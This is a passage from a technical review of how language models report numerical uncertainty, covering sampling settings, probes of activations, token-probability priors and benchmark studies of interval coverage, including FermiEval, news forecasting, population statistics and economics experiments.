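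The range from the lowest to the highest sample contains, on average, 67% of the distribution with five samples, 82% with ten, and exactly 90% with 19. The analyst's ten samples from the earlier table run from 79 to 121 thousand, a range that contains 92% of the analyst's distribution, which is more than the average for ten samples.

With more samples, the program has to leave some out to get a 90% interval. The interval from the *j*-th smallest to the *j*-th largest of *m* samples has a coverage of 1 − 2j/(m + 1), so with 100 samples the fifth from each end gives 90.1%. By default, the usual percentile functions in Python's NumPy and in R instead place p5 of 20 samples almost at the second smallest value. The resulting "90%" interval has a coverage of a little over 81%, even when the model's distribution is right. With 100 samples, the same functions give about 88%. The fair version of the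 CRPS corrects the score for a small ensemble, but it doesn't widen the interval.

Collecting more samples can't correct for a model whose answers vary too little. Suppose deliveries have a standard deviation of 12 thousand, and the model's answers have the right centre but a standard deviation of only 6 thousand. Even with unlimited samples, the range from p5 to p95 would contain the outcome 59% of the time. An evaluator who finds low coverage with ten samples should therefore compare it with 82% rather than 90% before attributing the shortfall to the model, and then collect more samples to see how much of the shortfall remains.

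### Temperature

Temperature changes the spread of an ensemble without changing what the model has learned. At temperature *T*, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to total 1. Temperatures below 1 favour likely tokens, and near 0 the software almost always picks the most likely one. This would be easy to interpret if each number were a single token. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 would keep its shape, and at a temperature of 0.5 its standard deviation would fall to 12 × √0.5, or about 8.5.

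But many numbers take several tokens, and the software applies the temperature to each token separately. Ansari therefore recomputed every token's probability at each temperature instead of adjusting the probabilities of whole numbers. In an invented example, a model begins its answer with 9 with probability 0.6 and then chooses evenly among the ten numbers from 90 to 99. Otherwise it answers 100. The most probable answer is 100, at 40%, while each of the others has 6%. Applying a temperature of 0.5 to whole answers would raise the probability of 100 to 82%. Applying it to each token lowers that probability to 31%, because 9 is the more likely first token. With a temperature of 0 applied to each token, the model never answers 100.

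The top-p setting can do more damage to the tails. It keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough for their probabilities to reach a chosen total, such as 95%. If the three possible leading digits have probabilities of 0.60, 0.37 and 0.03, the software discards the last one. If that digit is the 2 in a three-digit number, no value from 200 to 299 can appear in the ensemble, even though the model gave that range a 3% chance.

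Requeima and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.5 to 1.0 and top-p values from 0.5 to 1.0 and found that accuracy hardly changed. On one function, the average error of Llama-2-7B stayed between 0.032 and 0.036 across these settings. This suggests that the settings matter little for a point forecast taken from the median, but they may still affect intervals, because a change in temperature can narrow an ensemble without moving its median. They also noticed that turning top-p off sometimes produced extreme values, which have little effect on the median when they are rare but can badly distort a mean or a standard deviation.

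### Familiar numbers and post-training

Models also prefer some numbers for reasons unrelated to the quantity. *One Size Fits None* (2026) examined the portfolios that models recommend to investors and found that between 89% and 100% of the percentages were multiples of 5, compared with 20% if every whole percentage were equally common. When models had to search the web first, the share fell to between 63% and 69% for the GPT-5.4 family but only from 100% to 96% for GPT-4o. Human advisers round their recommendations too, so this isn't necessarily an error. In an ensemble, however, rounding can hide a narrow spread. Rounding the analyst's samples to the nearest 5 thousand would raise their standard deviation only from 12.0 to 12.1. But for a quantity with the same centre and a standard deviation of 2, 79% of the samples would round to exactly 100, and p25 and p75 would usually be equal.

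Models can also avoid round numbers. When Ansari asked chat models for a random whole number, they almost never gave a multiple of ten, although pretrained versions of the same models did so about as often as chance would predict. Asking for a random number is a useful test because no answer is more correct than another, so any concentration comes from the model's habits. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) found that Qwen3-4B put 79% of its probability on 17 when asked for a number between 1 and 30, while the larger Qwen3-8B divided almost all of its probability between 15 and 17. They also asked Qwen3-4B for a number between 1 and 40 in 16 different wordings, and the share of answers equal to 17 rose from 2% to 77% when they set a single internal value of the model to zero.

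Much of this concentration appears in post-training, when developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant by training it on instructions and on ratings of its answers. Ansari compared 15 pretrained models with their post-trained versions, and the post-trained version's answers were less uniform in every pair. For numbers up to 30, gemma-3-4b's distance from the uniform distribution rose from 0.135 to 0.966. The maximum, 0.967, would mean giving the same number every time. Sampling settings explain little of this concentration, since at a temperature of 1, a top-p of 0.95 typically added only 0.035 to the distance.

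This fits the argument about best estimates. Training that rewards individual answers doesn't reward a model for varying them if one answer scores best. This matters for forecasts too, because Gruver and colleagues found that the chat versions of LLaMA-2 usually had worse log scores and CRPS than the pretrained versions. GPT-4 also did worse than GPT-3, though this comparison is weaker because GPT-4 splits numbers into tokens differently. These models are old, but the post-training of current models still rewards individual answers, so a user should test the spread of an ensemble before relying on it.

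A test with real distributions suggests that a model's training also affects whether sampling answers or stating the distribution works better. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared models' predictions with the distribution of people's responses in behavioural experiments. The models either answered repeatedly as individuals or wrote out the distribution for the whole group. Most general-purpose models came closer to the human distribution when they wrote it out. Models trained specifically on human behaviour tended to do better when sampled, and one of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second on samples and last on written distributions. The test measured how well models predicted variation between people, so a model that gives the same sensible answer for every simulated person will do badly.

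For confidence in a single answer, however, what models say in words is less reliable than their token probabilities and more prone to overconfidence, according to a review by Steyvers and Peters summarised in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026). Epstein and colleagues also found that token-probability intervals had better coverage than stated ones. These results are compatible with *BehaviorBench*, because judging whether an answer is right is a different task from describing how a population varies.

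### Reading the samples' distribution before the model answers

Sampling is slow because the model must write every number token by token. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) asked whether the distribution of answers is already present in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading the prompt. They trained probes, small separate networks, to predict that distribution from the activations.

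Their main experiments used Llama-2-7B. They generated about 66,000 artificial series, including waves and random noise, each 3 to 40 values long. Values across the series ranged from below 1 to nearly 10,000. For each series they drew 100 samples of the next value, at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95. The probe received the activations of the model's last eight layers at the end of the series, a total of 32,768 numbers. One part of the probe predicted the order of magnitude of the answer, and another predicted its value on that scale. This division kept the largest numbers from dominating the training.

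The probes estimated the centre of the samples well. They identified the right order of magnitude more than 90% of the time. On series with values between −1 and 1, the probe for the mean had an average squared error of 0.006, compared with 0.087 for a guess that repeated the last value. The answer the model gives at a temperature of 0 was the hardest to predict. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that this is because it is a by-product of choosing tokens one at a time, as in the invented example where the most probable number never appears.

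To recover the spread of the model's samples, a probe was trained with the pinball loss to predict seven of their quantiles, from p2.5 to p97.5. The probe was then evaluated by counting how many of the samples fell inside its predicted intervals.

| Nominal level | Share of Llama-2-7B's own samples inside |
|---|---|
| 50% | 48.2% to 52.7% |
| 90% | 90.5% to 91.3% |
| 95% | 95.4% to 96.1% |

The ranges cover four sets of series on different scales. Results at the 90% level were similar for Llama-3-8B and slightly lower for Phi-3.5-mini, at 87.3% to 89.3%. The tests covered five open models in total.

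These figures show that the probe predicts what the model would answer, not that the model's answers are calibrated. In the earlier example, the standard deviation was 6 thousand for the model's samples and 12 thousand for deliveries. A perfect probe's 90% interval for that model would contain 90% of the samples but only 59% of the outcomes. Piskorz and colleagues compared the point forecasts with the true next value, but not the intervals. The probe's squared error was 0.0562, almost the same as the 0.0555 from averaging the model's 100 samples, and about as good as averaging 20 to 25 of them.

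The probe also became less reliable on unfamiliar data. The test used about 45,000 real sequences from 31 collections, such as US births and airline passengers. When the probe was trained on sequences from every collection, its 90% intervals contained 88.5% of the model's samples for sequences left out of training. This fell to 82.1% when whole collections were left out, and to 67.7% when the probe was trained only on artificial series. The authors suspect the drop is mainly due to the range of the real samples, which ran from thousandths to tens of trillions.

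A trained probe took 0.034 seconds to produce an estimate, while one sample took 1.59 seconds. But 100 samples took only 3.28 seconds, because the hardware generates them together. The probe requires access to the model's activations, new training for every model, and 100 samples for each series in its training data. It is therefore worthwhile for someone who makes a very large number of similar forecasts with one open model, but sampling is simpler for a few questions. More generally, Llama-2-7B's activations contain information about the spread of its answers before it writes the first digit.

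### A distribution for correlations

Digit probabilities have also been useful for questions that come with no data. Gong and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior*, wanted to find surprising correlations in large collections of data. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities move together. They gave GPT-4o descriptions of two variables, asked for the correlation, and built a distribution from the token probabilities. An observed correlation counts as surprising if it has a low density under this distribution.

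Their program takes the most likely tokens at each position of a single answer, combines them into every valid number, and multiplies the token probabilities to get each number's probability. It adds the probabilities of different spellings of the same value, such as "0.65" and ".65". This takes less compute than sampling but is only approximate. For example, if the model wrote "0.65", the program has only the probabilities of digits that follow a positive sign and must reuse them for negative numbers.

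The result is a set of spikes at particular values, so Gong and Castro Fernandez replaced each spike with a small bell curve and cut off the combined curve at −1 and 1. The width of the bell curves mattered more than anything else. They chose a standard deviation of 0.4 because it gave the best average log score on 300 correlations with known values. They then tested the method on 2,096 other pairs of variables.

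| Distribution | Coverage of 95% intervals | Log score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from −1 to 1 | 92.3% | 0.69 |
| Token probabilities, width tuned on known cases | 89.2% | 0.27 |
| Token probabilities, standard smoothing rule | 59.9% | 1.73 |
| Mean and standard deviation stated by the model | 49.1% | 4.10 |

These figures are measured against true values, unlike the coverage of the probes. They show that GPT-4o's token probabilities were far too concentrated, because with the standard smoothing rule they scored worse than a distribution that assumes no knowledge. Most of the tuned version's width comes from the 300 known cases. Even if the model put all its probability on a correlation of 0.5, the smoothed 95% interval would run from −0.30 to 0.95. The model still contributed useful information about the centre, since the tuned version had a much better log score than the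 uniform distribution and predicted the right sign 78.8% of the time.

The stated distributions failed for a different reason. GPT-4o gave a standard deviation of exactly 0.1 for 74% of the pairs. Gong and Castro Fernandez suggest that this is the standard error of a correlation estimated from 100 observations, which is 1/√99, or about 0.1, when the true correlation is zero. If so, this is another case of a model giving the wrong kind of uncertainty. To test this, they replaced the variable names with random strings, which gave the model no information about the correlation. It predicted a correlation of zero all 50 times and gave a standard deviation of 0.1 in 46 of them, whereas a uniform distribution over all possible correlations has a standard deviation of 0.58.

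## How often do models' ranges contain the truth?

In most tests, models' ranges contain the truth less often than their stated confidence implies, as people's ranges do. The shortfall varies widely. In one study, a weak model's 95% intervals contained the truth about 9% of the time, while in another, 80% intervals from several recent models contained it about 80% of the time.

### Powers of ten

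Epstein and colleagues built the FermiEval benchmark from estimation questions used in the Science Olympiad, an American school competition. Each answer is a power of ten, such as 10³ newtons for the force on a tennis ball served at 120 miles per hour. They tested three small commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a version of Grok) on 500 questions, asking for intervals at four confidence levels from 90% to 99.8%. On average, the 99% intervals contained the answer only 65% of the time. Three open models were also overconfident.

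Coverage hardly changed with the requested confidence level. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained the answer 63% of the time at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. Each figure has a standard error of about two percentage points, so there is no sign of a rise. If uncertainty follows a bell curve, a 99% interval should be 57% wider than a 90% one. The prompt required both bounds to be whole powers of ten, which may have hidden small changes in width. But this rule should also have raised coverage, because the bounds of a correct interval have to be rounded outwards.

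Intervals built from GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities contained the truth more often than its stated intervals did (85% against 63% at the 90% level). At the 95% and 99% levels, they contained it 89% and 90% of the time. To build them, Epstein and colleagues added exponents, most probable first, until their total probability passed the target, then took the range from the lowest to the highest. One unlikely exponent far from the others can make such an interval very wide. This may be why the method scored worse than stated intervals at the 90% level, although it scored better at the two higher levels.

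The stated intervals often missed the true answer by a lot. At the 99% level, the interval score adds 200 points for each power of ten by which an interval misses, and GPT-4o-mini averaged 237.6. Since 36% of its intervals missed, the average miss was a little over three powers of ten, or a factor of more than a thousand. A few extreme answers may account for much of this average, because the true answers range from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰.

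Some of the misses may also come from errors in the answer key. The key gives 10¹³ as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. The state has an area of about 119,000 square kilometres and a penny is 19 millimetres across, so covering it would take more than 3 × 10¹⁴ pennies. A model that answered "10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵" would be right, but the benchmark would count its answer as a miss. The paper prints only four questions with their answers, including this one, so the other answers in the key are worth checking before treating 65% as precise.

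### Questions from the news

Qin and Andriushchenko tested 11 larger models on 1,000 questions generated from news articles. In the main test, each model could search a collection of about 320,000 articles before giving a 90% prediction interval. None reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest coverage, at 62.7% and 61.5%. The standard error is about 1.3 points, so chance cannot explain the shortfall, though it might explain the order of the top three.

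Coverage may be even lower on open questions. Qin and Andriushchenko tried to filter out questions that a model could answer from memory or by looking up a fact, but two of the three examples they print seem answerable in one of these ways. Governments agreed on the $300 billion climate finance commitment in November 2024, and investigators had put the death toll of the June 2025 Air India crash at 260 by July. A model that has memorized such a figure or looks it up can give a very narrow interval that still contains the true value.

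Weaker models such as GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2 improved clearly when they could search, while the leading models improved less. Two models had slightly lower coverage with the search tool than with a short background text. GPT-5.1 had 74.6% with search and 76% to 78% with the text, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 68.0% with search and 70% to 73% with the text. Coverage fell from about 86% on questions where a model searched once to 65% where it searched for five rounds. More searching probably didn't cause this fall, since models search longer on hard questions.

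Coverage was lower for large quantities. Most models covered more than 80% of true values between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of those above 100,000, and several covered less than 50% of the latter. Small counts are easier to cover because there are few whole numbers to choose from. Grouping questions by the true value also exaggerates the pattern. The analyst from the earlier examples is perfectly calibrated, with a 90% interval from 80 to 120 thousand, but has zero coverage among quarters when deliveries exceed 120 thousand. Similarly, the group with the largest true values includes many questions whose outcomes were unexpectedly large. Grouping by the model's median forecast would avoid this problem, but some decline would probably remain because the groups span such a wide range of sizes.

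Coverage also depended on the prompt's wording. When the prompt didn't ask for a 90% level, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2%, and its mean log interval score worsened from 7.3 to 11.4. Claude Opus 4.6's coverage fell by a similar amount, from 73.6% to 67.0%. A user who just asks for "a range" will therefore get one that misses the answer about a third of the time. These misses don't show overconfidence, since the intervals had no stated probability of containing the answer. Three models also gave intervals at the 80%, 90% and 95% levels. Unlike GPT-4o-mini, they widened their intervals as the level rose, but not by enough, so their coverage fell further below the stated level.

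### Population statistics

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) reported the lowest coverage, in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*. They asked 11 models 400 questions about averages and percentages in particular groups, such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious. To keep models from simply recalling published numbers, they calculated the answers from raw data from a personality survey, an American health survey, international health statistics and the jobs website Glassdoor. The models' 95% intervals contained the answer 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. Claude Opus 4.5 had 42.6% coverage, GPT-5.2 had 20.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 had 9.5%.

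Many of these intervals were in the wrong place as well as too narrow. On the American health survey, the models' median estimate was 18.0%, while the median true value was 40.3%. An interval a few points wide is too narrow to cover a gap that large. Haiku's median error was about 90% of the true value, compared with 23% for Opus. An error as large as Haiku's could come from confusing units, since a model that writes 0.4 instead of 40% is wrong by 99%. The validity check that Hobor and colleagues describe looked for three numbers in each answer, which would not catch this mistake.

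Most of the models answered at low, medium and high reasoning effort, settings that control how much they write before answering. Higher effort widened the intervals but did not significantly improve coverage when Hobor and colleagues pooled the models. The comparison is imperfect because some models answered different questions at each setting. DeepSeek-Reasoner, for example, gave no valid answer to 89% of the questions at low effort because it used up its token budget on reasoning.

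In the news test, more reasoning effort improved coverage for some models. Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65.4% at low effort to 72.6% at high effort, and Sonnet 4.5's rose from 69.9% to 72.7%. GPT-5.1's rose from 77.1% at low effort to 78.4% at medium, then fell to 76.0% at high. More reasoning can help when a model has relevant evidence to work through, such as the background text in this test, but it is less useful when the model has to guess an unpublished statistic from memory.

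Searching the web didn't reliably help with these statistics either. In a small trial with 25 questions from each source, it more than doubled Sonnet 4.5's median error and raised Gemini 3 Pro's by 77%. The exact statistics had not been published, so searches may have returned figures for a different group or year.

### Did the models report sampling error?

Coverage of 9% to 44% is so low that the models may have been answering a different question. One of the prompts printed by Hobor and colleagues asks for a percentage and "a 95% confidence interval". In a survey report, such an interval normally accounts only for the error from interviewing a sample instead of the whole population, not for the chance that someone quoting the survey from memory has the wrong number.

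A rough calculation shows that this reading fits the results. Suppose 20% of a group score very high on a trait, and the survey reached 500 of its members, the minimum that Hobor and colleagues give as an example. The standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8/500), or 1.8 percentage points, so the usual 95% confidence interval is 20% plus or minus 3.5 points, which is 17.5% of the estimate on each side. Opus 4.5's median error was 23% of the true value. If its errors follow a bell curve, an interval this wide will contain the truth 39% of the time, and Opus's actual coverage was 42.6%. The same calculation gives about 21% for GPT-5.2, whose actual coverage was 20.0%.

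The close match is partly luck. With 2,000 people in the group, the interval would be half as wide and the predicted coverage for Opus would be only 20%. A model that always added and subtracted about a sixth of its estimate, for whatever reason, would also produce these results. So sampling error could explain the coverage, but the calculation doesn't show that it does. GPT-4o's usual standard deviation of 0.1 for correlations, described earlier, also looks like sampling error.

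Sampling error can't be the only cause of overconfidence. Models were also asked for a "confidence interval" in FermiEval, but people don't use surveys to estimate quantities like the number of pennies that would cover Pennsylvania. Coverage also fell short on the news questions, where models were asked for a prediction interval. Renda and colleagues found overconfidence even though their prompts explained which uncertainty they wanted. A direct test would be to ask the same models the same 400 questions twice, once with the original wording and once with a request for a range that allows for the model's own mistakes.

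### Tests of newer models

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) named both kinds of uncertainty in the prompt. Models read the public plans for economics studies, nearly all of them randomised experiments, and predicted the effects that the researchers would report. They gave a 10th and a 90th percentile for each effect, which form an 80% interval. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers whose results first appeared in 2026. Vivalt tested each model only on papers released after its knowledge cutoff, which left 862 questions from 21 papers for the newest model, GPT-6 Astra.

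For five of the six models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra), the ranges contained the true value between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time. The rate for GPT-5.1 was 65.3%, the only one for which Vivalt could reject the hypothesis that the true rate was 80%. But the test could easily miss a shortfall of several points, because ranges for questions about the same experiment tend to be right or wrong together, which makes the effective sample size closer to the number of papers than to the number of questions.

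The clearer prompt can't fully explain this better result, because GPT-5.1 received it too. The uncertainty in these questions may also be easier to estimate. Among results with a known standard error, sampling noise in the experiments accounted for 39% of Astra's mean squared error (0.0091 of 0.0236). A model can estimate the likely size of that noise from the planned number of participants. Most reported effects are also fairly small, so a model that has learned the usual range of effects can already estimate fairly well how far off it might be.

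The models' intervals were also generally wider on questions where their errors were larger. Qin and Andriushchenko report a similar pattern for news questions, but they divided both the width and the error by the true value. An unexpectedly small outcome makes both ratios large, so the pattern would appear even if the widths were unrelated to the errors. Vivalt's analysis doesn't have this problem.

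Some of the same models gave overconfident ranges when they had to estimate effects from data. In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) generated artificial worlds in which they knew the true effect of one variable on another. They gave each of twelve AI agents a description and a table of data, and the agents could write and run code to analyse the data. The agents used GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM 5.3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3, Kimi K2.6, K2-MoVA 36B-A4B, Qwen 3.6 35B and Gemma 4 26B. On both of the study's exams, one modelled on real research problems and a harder one, their 95% intervals for the average effect contained the true value less than 95% of the time.

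About three quarters of the misses came from intervals that were in roughly the right place but too narrow. A possible reason is measurement error. Leban and colleagues often replaced an important variable with several noisy measurements of it, and used the noisiest ones in the hard exam. Standard statistical software calculates a confidence interval on the assumption that the chosen analysis is correct. If an agent puts noisy measurements into an ordinary regression and copies the interval from the output, that interval leaves out the error the measurements introduce. This would be the same sampling-error mistake, but coming from the software the agent ran.

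*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) also tests recent models, including Fable, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on simulated epidemics. It scores their forecasts with the CRPS, which doesn't by itself show whether their ranges were too narrow.

### Why the figures differ so much

The studies use different nominal levels, so their coverage figures are hard to compare. The last column of the table therefore gives the factor by which the intervals would have to widen to reach their nominal level if the forecasts were unbiased and the errors followed a bell curve. For example, the factor is 2.4 for people whose 90% intervals contain the answer half the time.

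| Questions and models | Nominal level | Coverage | Widening needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of ten, average of three small models | 99% | 65% | 2.8 |
| News, best of 11 models | 90% | 79% | 1.3 |
| News, worst of 11 models | 90% | 62% | 1.9 |
| Population statistics, best result | 95% | 44% | 3.4 |
| Population statistics, worst result | 95% | 9% | 17 |
| Economics experiments, GPT-5.1 | 80% | 65% | 1.4 |
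| Economics experiments, five other models | 80% | 75% to 83% | 0.9 to 1.1 |

The choice of models explains only part of this variation. Opus 4.6 was clearly overconfident on the news questions, where its 90% intervals contained 73.6% of the answers, but close to calibrated on the experimental results, where its 80% intervals contained at least 74.7%. GPT-6 Astra was among the well-calibrated models in the economics test, but Leban and colleagues found that intervals were its weakest area. A coverage figure, such as 75% for a model's 90% intervals, is therefore incomplete without the subject of the questions.

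The tests differ in how much the model can learn about its own likely error. The plan for an experiment gives the number of participants, and past experiments show how large effects usually are. A news article may give last year's value and the recent trend. A question about conscientious Germans gives the model almost nothing to help it judge how good its guess is.

How often a model's range contains the truth also depends on how precise the answer must be. In FermiEval, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two can still round to the correct power of ten. For a population percentage, the same error would put the estimate far outside an interval of plus or minus 3.5 points. A model that gives intervals of the usual width will therefore look much worse on questions with precise answers, even if its estimates are off by the same factor on both kinds of question.

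The wording of the prompts probably adds to the gap, since the study with the lowest coverage used prompts for confidence intervals around survey statistics, and the study with the best coverage used prompts that spelled out what the range should include. But the studies also used different questions and mostly different models, so we can't tell from them how much of the gap is due to the wording.

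### The perception-tunnel theory

Epstein and colleagues offer a theory of why GPT-4o-mini's coverage stayed near 65% whatever level they requested. They suppose that a model's knowledge implies a full distribution *F*, but that each answer is based on only one slice of *F*, as if that slice were the whole distribution. They call this a perception tunnel. The slice always contains the same share of the probability, β, but it starts at a random level *I* of the CDF, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 − β.

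For an interval with a nominal level of 1 − α, the model reports the α/2 and 1 − α/2 quantiles of the slice. In the full distribution, these bounds are at the levels

I + βα/2 and I + β(1 − α/2).

The difference between them is β(1 − α), which is the interval's actual chance of containing the truth if *F* is correct. If β is 0.65, coverage should be 58.5% at the 90% level, 61.8% at 95% and 64.4% at 99%, and it can never exceed 65%. GPT-4o-mini's figures of 63%, 59% and 64% fit this fairly well. If its intervals were instead too narrow by a constant factor on a bell curve, coverage would have risen from 63% at the 90% level to about 84% at 99%.

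The theory also leads to a remedy. Suppose the analyst's distribution for deliveries, *F*, has a mean of 100 thousand and a standard deviation of 12 thousand, and β is 0.65. If the slice is in the middle, the "90%" interval runs from about 90 to 110 thousand. Over many requests, the lower bound varies between 78 and 96 thousand and the upper bound between 104 and 122 thousand. Epstein and colleagues propose an estimator that takes the 5th percentile of the lower bounds and the 95th percentile of the upper bounds.

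This works because the levels of the lower bounds are spread evenly from 3.25% to 38.25% of *F*, and the point 5% of the way along that range is 3.25 + 0.05 × 35 = 5%. The upper bounds work the same way. The estimator therefore approaches the correct interval, 80 to 120 thousand, and the user doesn't need to know β. With 100 requests, the level of the estimated lower bound would usually be within about one percentage point of the intended 5%.

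Epstein and colleagues prove that the estimator works if the theory is true, but they don't test it on a model. They make the theory more plausible by suggesting that a model reasoning in writing follows one line of thought at a time, so its final answer reflects only that line. This could produce results like the earlier example, in which five runs each put nearly all their probability on a different number. If the suggestion is right, asking the model repeatedly would recover some of the missing uncertainty.

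The tunnel theory's good fit to the coverage figures is weak evidence, though, because β can differ between models and questions, which lets the theory match almost any amount of overconfidence. A model that gives the same interval whatever level the prompt specifies would also have flat coverage. Asking for 50% intervals would help distinguish these explanations. With β at 0.65, the tunnel theory predicts coverage of 32.5%, whereas a model that ignores the level would stay near 63%.

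The theory also makes the stronger prediction that an overconfident model's bounds should move a lot from one answer to the next. But GPT-4o's answers hardly moved when Gong and Castro Fernandez asked it about correlations between variables with meaningless names. If each answer had been based on a random slice of a wide distribution, the central estimate should have varied. The theory can still hold only if the full distribution was itself very narrow, but then combining many answers wouldn't help.

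Vivalt's repeated runs are a little more favourable to the theory. GPT-5.1, the most overconfident model in that test, also changed its central forecasts most when the same request was repeated, by an average of 0.040 standard deviations of the outcome, compared with 0.011 to 0.019 for the other models. But a model with noisier answers would show the same pattern even if the theory were wrong.

The size of the misses in FermiEval is harder to explain. If a model's intervals reflect only 65% of a sound distribution, they will miss often, but a typical miss should be modest compared with their width. The misses in FermiEval average more than three powers of ten, so they look more like mistakes in the reasoning or in the answer key. The estimator can't correct these, because it recovers the model's own distribution, including any error in it. For example, if every answer puts the prevalence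 of a disease near 18% when it is really 40%, combining a hundred answers will give a range around 18%.

### Forecasting bots against professionals

Forecasting bots usually combine several answers, often from several models, and their recent results are better. Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, which it selects by their performance on other questions. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team's average score against the professionals was −23.2 on 21 numeric questions. Metaculus reports a score of +3.47 on 21 different numeric questions in spring 2026, which means the bots were ahead. Over all question types, the bots were slightly behind in 2026, at −1.25.

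Metaculus gives no confidence interval for either numeric result, because the samples are small and the scores didn't pass a test for normality, but the overall results allow a rough estimate. In spring 2026, the 95% confidence interval for the average score over 99 questions ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which implies a standard deviation of about 18 for scores on single questions. If scores on numeric questions vary as much as the rest, the interval for the average over 21 of them runs from about −5 to 12. The same calculation for 2025 gives about −42 to −4.

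The professionals were probably better on numeric questions in 2025, but the bots' lead in 2026 could easily be chance. The bots' improvement between those years is better supported than their lead, since the difference of 26.7 points is about 2.7 times its standard error. This ratio may still overstate the evidence, because one badly wrong numeric forecast can lose a team many points, which would make scores on these questions more variable than average.

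Some of the improvement may have come from fixing technical faults. In 2025, one bot maker reported that its biggest loss came from getting "millions" wrong in a CDF, and another said that about 30% of its runs on numeric and multiple-choice questions failed. Metaculus left the upper and lower limits of numeric questions out of the prompts for its own bots, three of which were on the 2025 team. It has since improved how its prompts handle these limits. The 2025 result also omits some of the worst forecasts, because the platform rejected any that put almost no probability inside the question's range.

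A team can score well even if none of its models gives ranges of the right width, because disagreement between members widens the team's averaged CDF, as described earlier. The score is also relative, so the bots could beat the professionals while both teams were overconfident, and only coverage figures for the two teams would reveal this. It would take about a hundred numeric questions to distinguish the 3.47-point lead from zero.

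## Does the form of the question change what a model reports?

Only one published study seems to have asked models for the same continuous quantities in several written formats and scored the answers, and it found little difference. The studies that report large format effects mostly concern the probabilities of events, or the shares of people who choose each survey answer. In experiments on people by Haran and colleagues, asking participants to spread probability over bins raised the coverage of their 90% intervals by 14 to 45 percentage points. If models responded as strongly, changing the question's format would be an easy way to correct their narrow ranges.

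### Three formats for the same statistics

Renda and colleagues made this comparison with OpenEstimate, their benchmark of 178 population statistics. Of these, 74 come from an American health survey, 61 from PitchBook's data on private companies and 43 from the jobs website Glassdoor. Nineteen describe a whole dataset. The others describe groups defined by up to three conditions, such as the average weight of adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have high cholesterol.

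The benchmark compares each model with a baseline built from a small sample of real data. Suppose a model has to estimate the average weight of a group of men whose weights have a standard deviation of 45 pounds. The baseline is a distribution based only on the weights of five of the men, chosen at random. The average of five weights has a standard error of 45/√5, or about 20 pounds, so a model needs only rough knowledge of the subject to do better.

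The central estimate from o4-mini was closer to the truth than the average of five samples for 70% of the health statistics, 60% of the company statistics and 39% of the job statistics. Against the average of 30 samples, these figures fell to 36%, 38% and 9%. Combining the model's distributions with five samples still beat using the five samples alone in 72% to 77% of cases.

Relative to this baseline, o3-mini and o4-mini had the best overall CRPS. Every model scored about the same as the baseline on the company statistics. On the health statistics, the smaller models did much worse, and the smallest Llama model's CRPS was 20 times the baseline's, probably because of the unit errors described earlier.

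The best models were overconfident on the company and health statistics but underconfident on the job statistics. If bell-curve forecasts are well calibrated, 80% of true values fall within 1.28 standard deviations of the forecast's centre. For the company statistics, 80% fell within about three standard deviations, so the distributions should have been about 2.3 times as wide. A format that widened every answer would therefore have helped on the company and health statistics but done harm on the job statistics.

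Renda and colleagues asked GPT-4o and o4-mini for the same statistics in three formats: the parameters of a distribution family, five quantiles, and a mean with a standard deviation. They compared the accuracy, calibration, CRPS and stated spread of the answers, and judged that the format had no "consequential impact". In their abstract they mention a modest improvement from the choice of format, so the results were probably close but not identical.

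A test of this size can detect only fairly large effects. Suppose changing the format turns a hit into a miss, or a miss into a hit, on 20% of the questions. The difference in coverage between two formats then has a standard error of √(0.2/178), or 3.4 percentage points, and the study has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 9 points. Within a single domain, the difference would have to be 15 to 19 points for the same chance of detection. The test could have detected an effect as large as the one bins have on people, but it would probably have missed one like the 7-point drop for GPT-5.4 when Qin and Andriushchenko left the 90% level out of their prompt.

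The calibration measure is also noisy. It adds up how far the share of true values in each quarter of the predicted distribution is from 25%. Even a perfectly calibrated model would score about 0.10 by chance with 178 questions, and about 0.21 with the 43 job statistics.

The CRPS is less noisy in this respect, but it responds only weakly to width. In the earlier example of a model with the right centre but half the right spread, doubling the spread would raise the coverage of the 90% intervals from 59% to 90% but lower the average CRPS by less than 8%. If the ratio between the two formats' scores typically varies by a factor of 1.6 between questions, the smallest difference that a comparison on 178 questions can reliably detect is about 11%, so it could miss a doubling of the spread. The comparison of stated standard deviations would have revealed a doubling, however. The result therefore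 makes a very large effect on these two models unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible.

### What else can make two formats differ

Even a clear difference between two formats would not prove that the model had reported a different belief, because the method used to convert the answers into CDFs can also cause a difference. In the earlier example with the analyst's five quantiles, spreading the tails evenly over a wide range worsened the average CRPS by about 11%. Making the whole distribution half as wide worsened it by less. An evaluator who used that rule for quantiles, but fitted a bell curve to a mean and standard deviation, would conclude that models are worse at quantiles.

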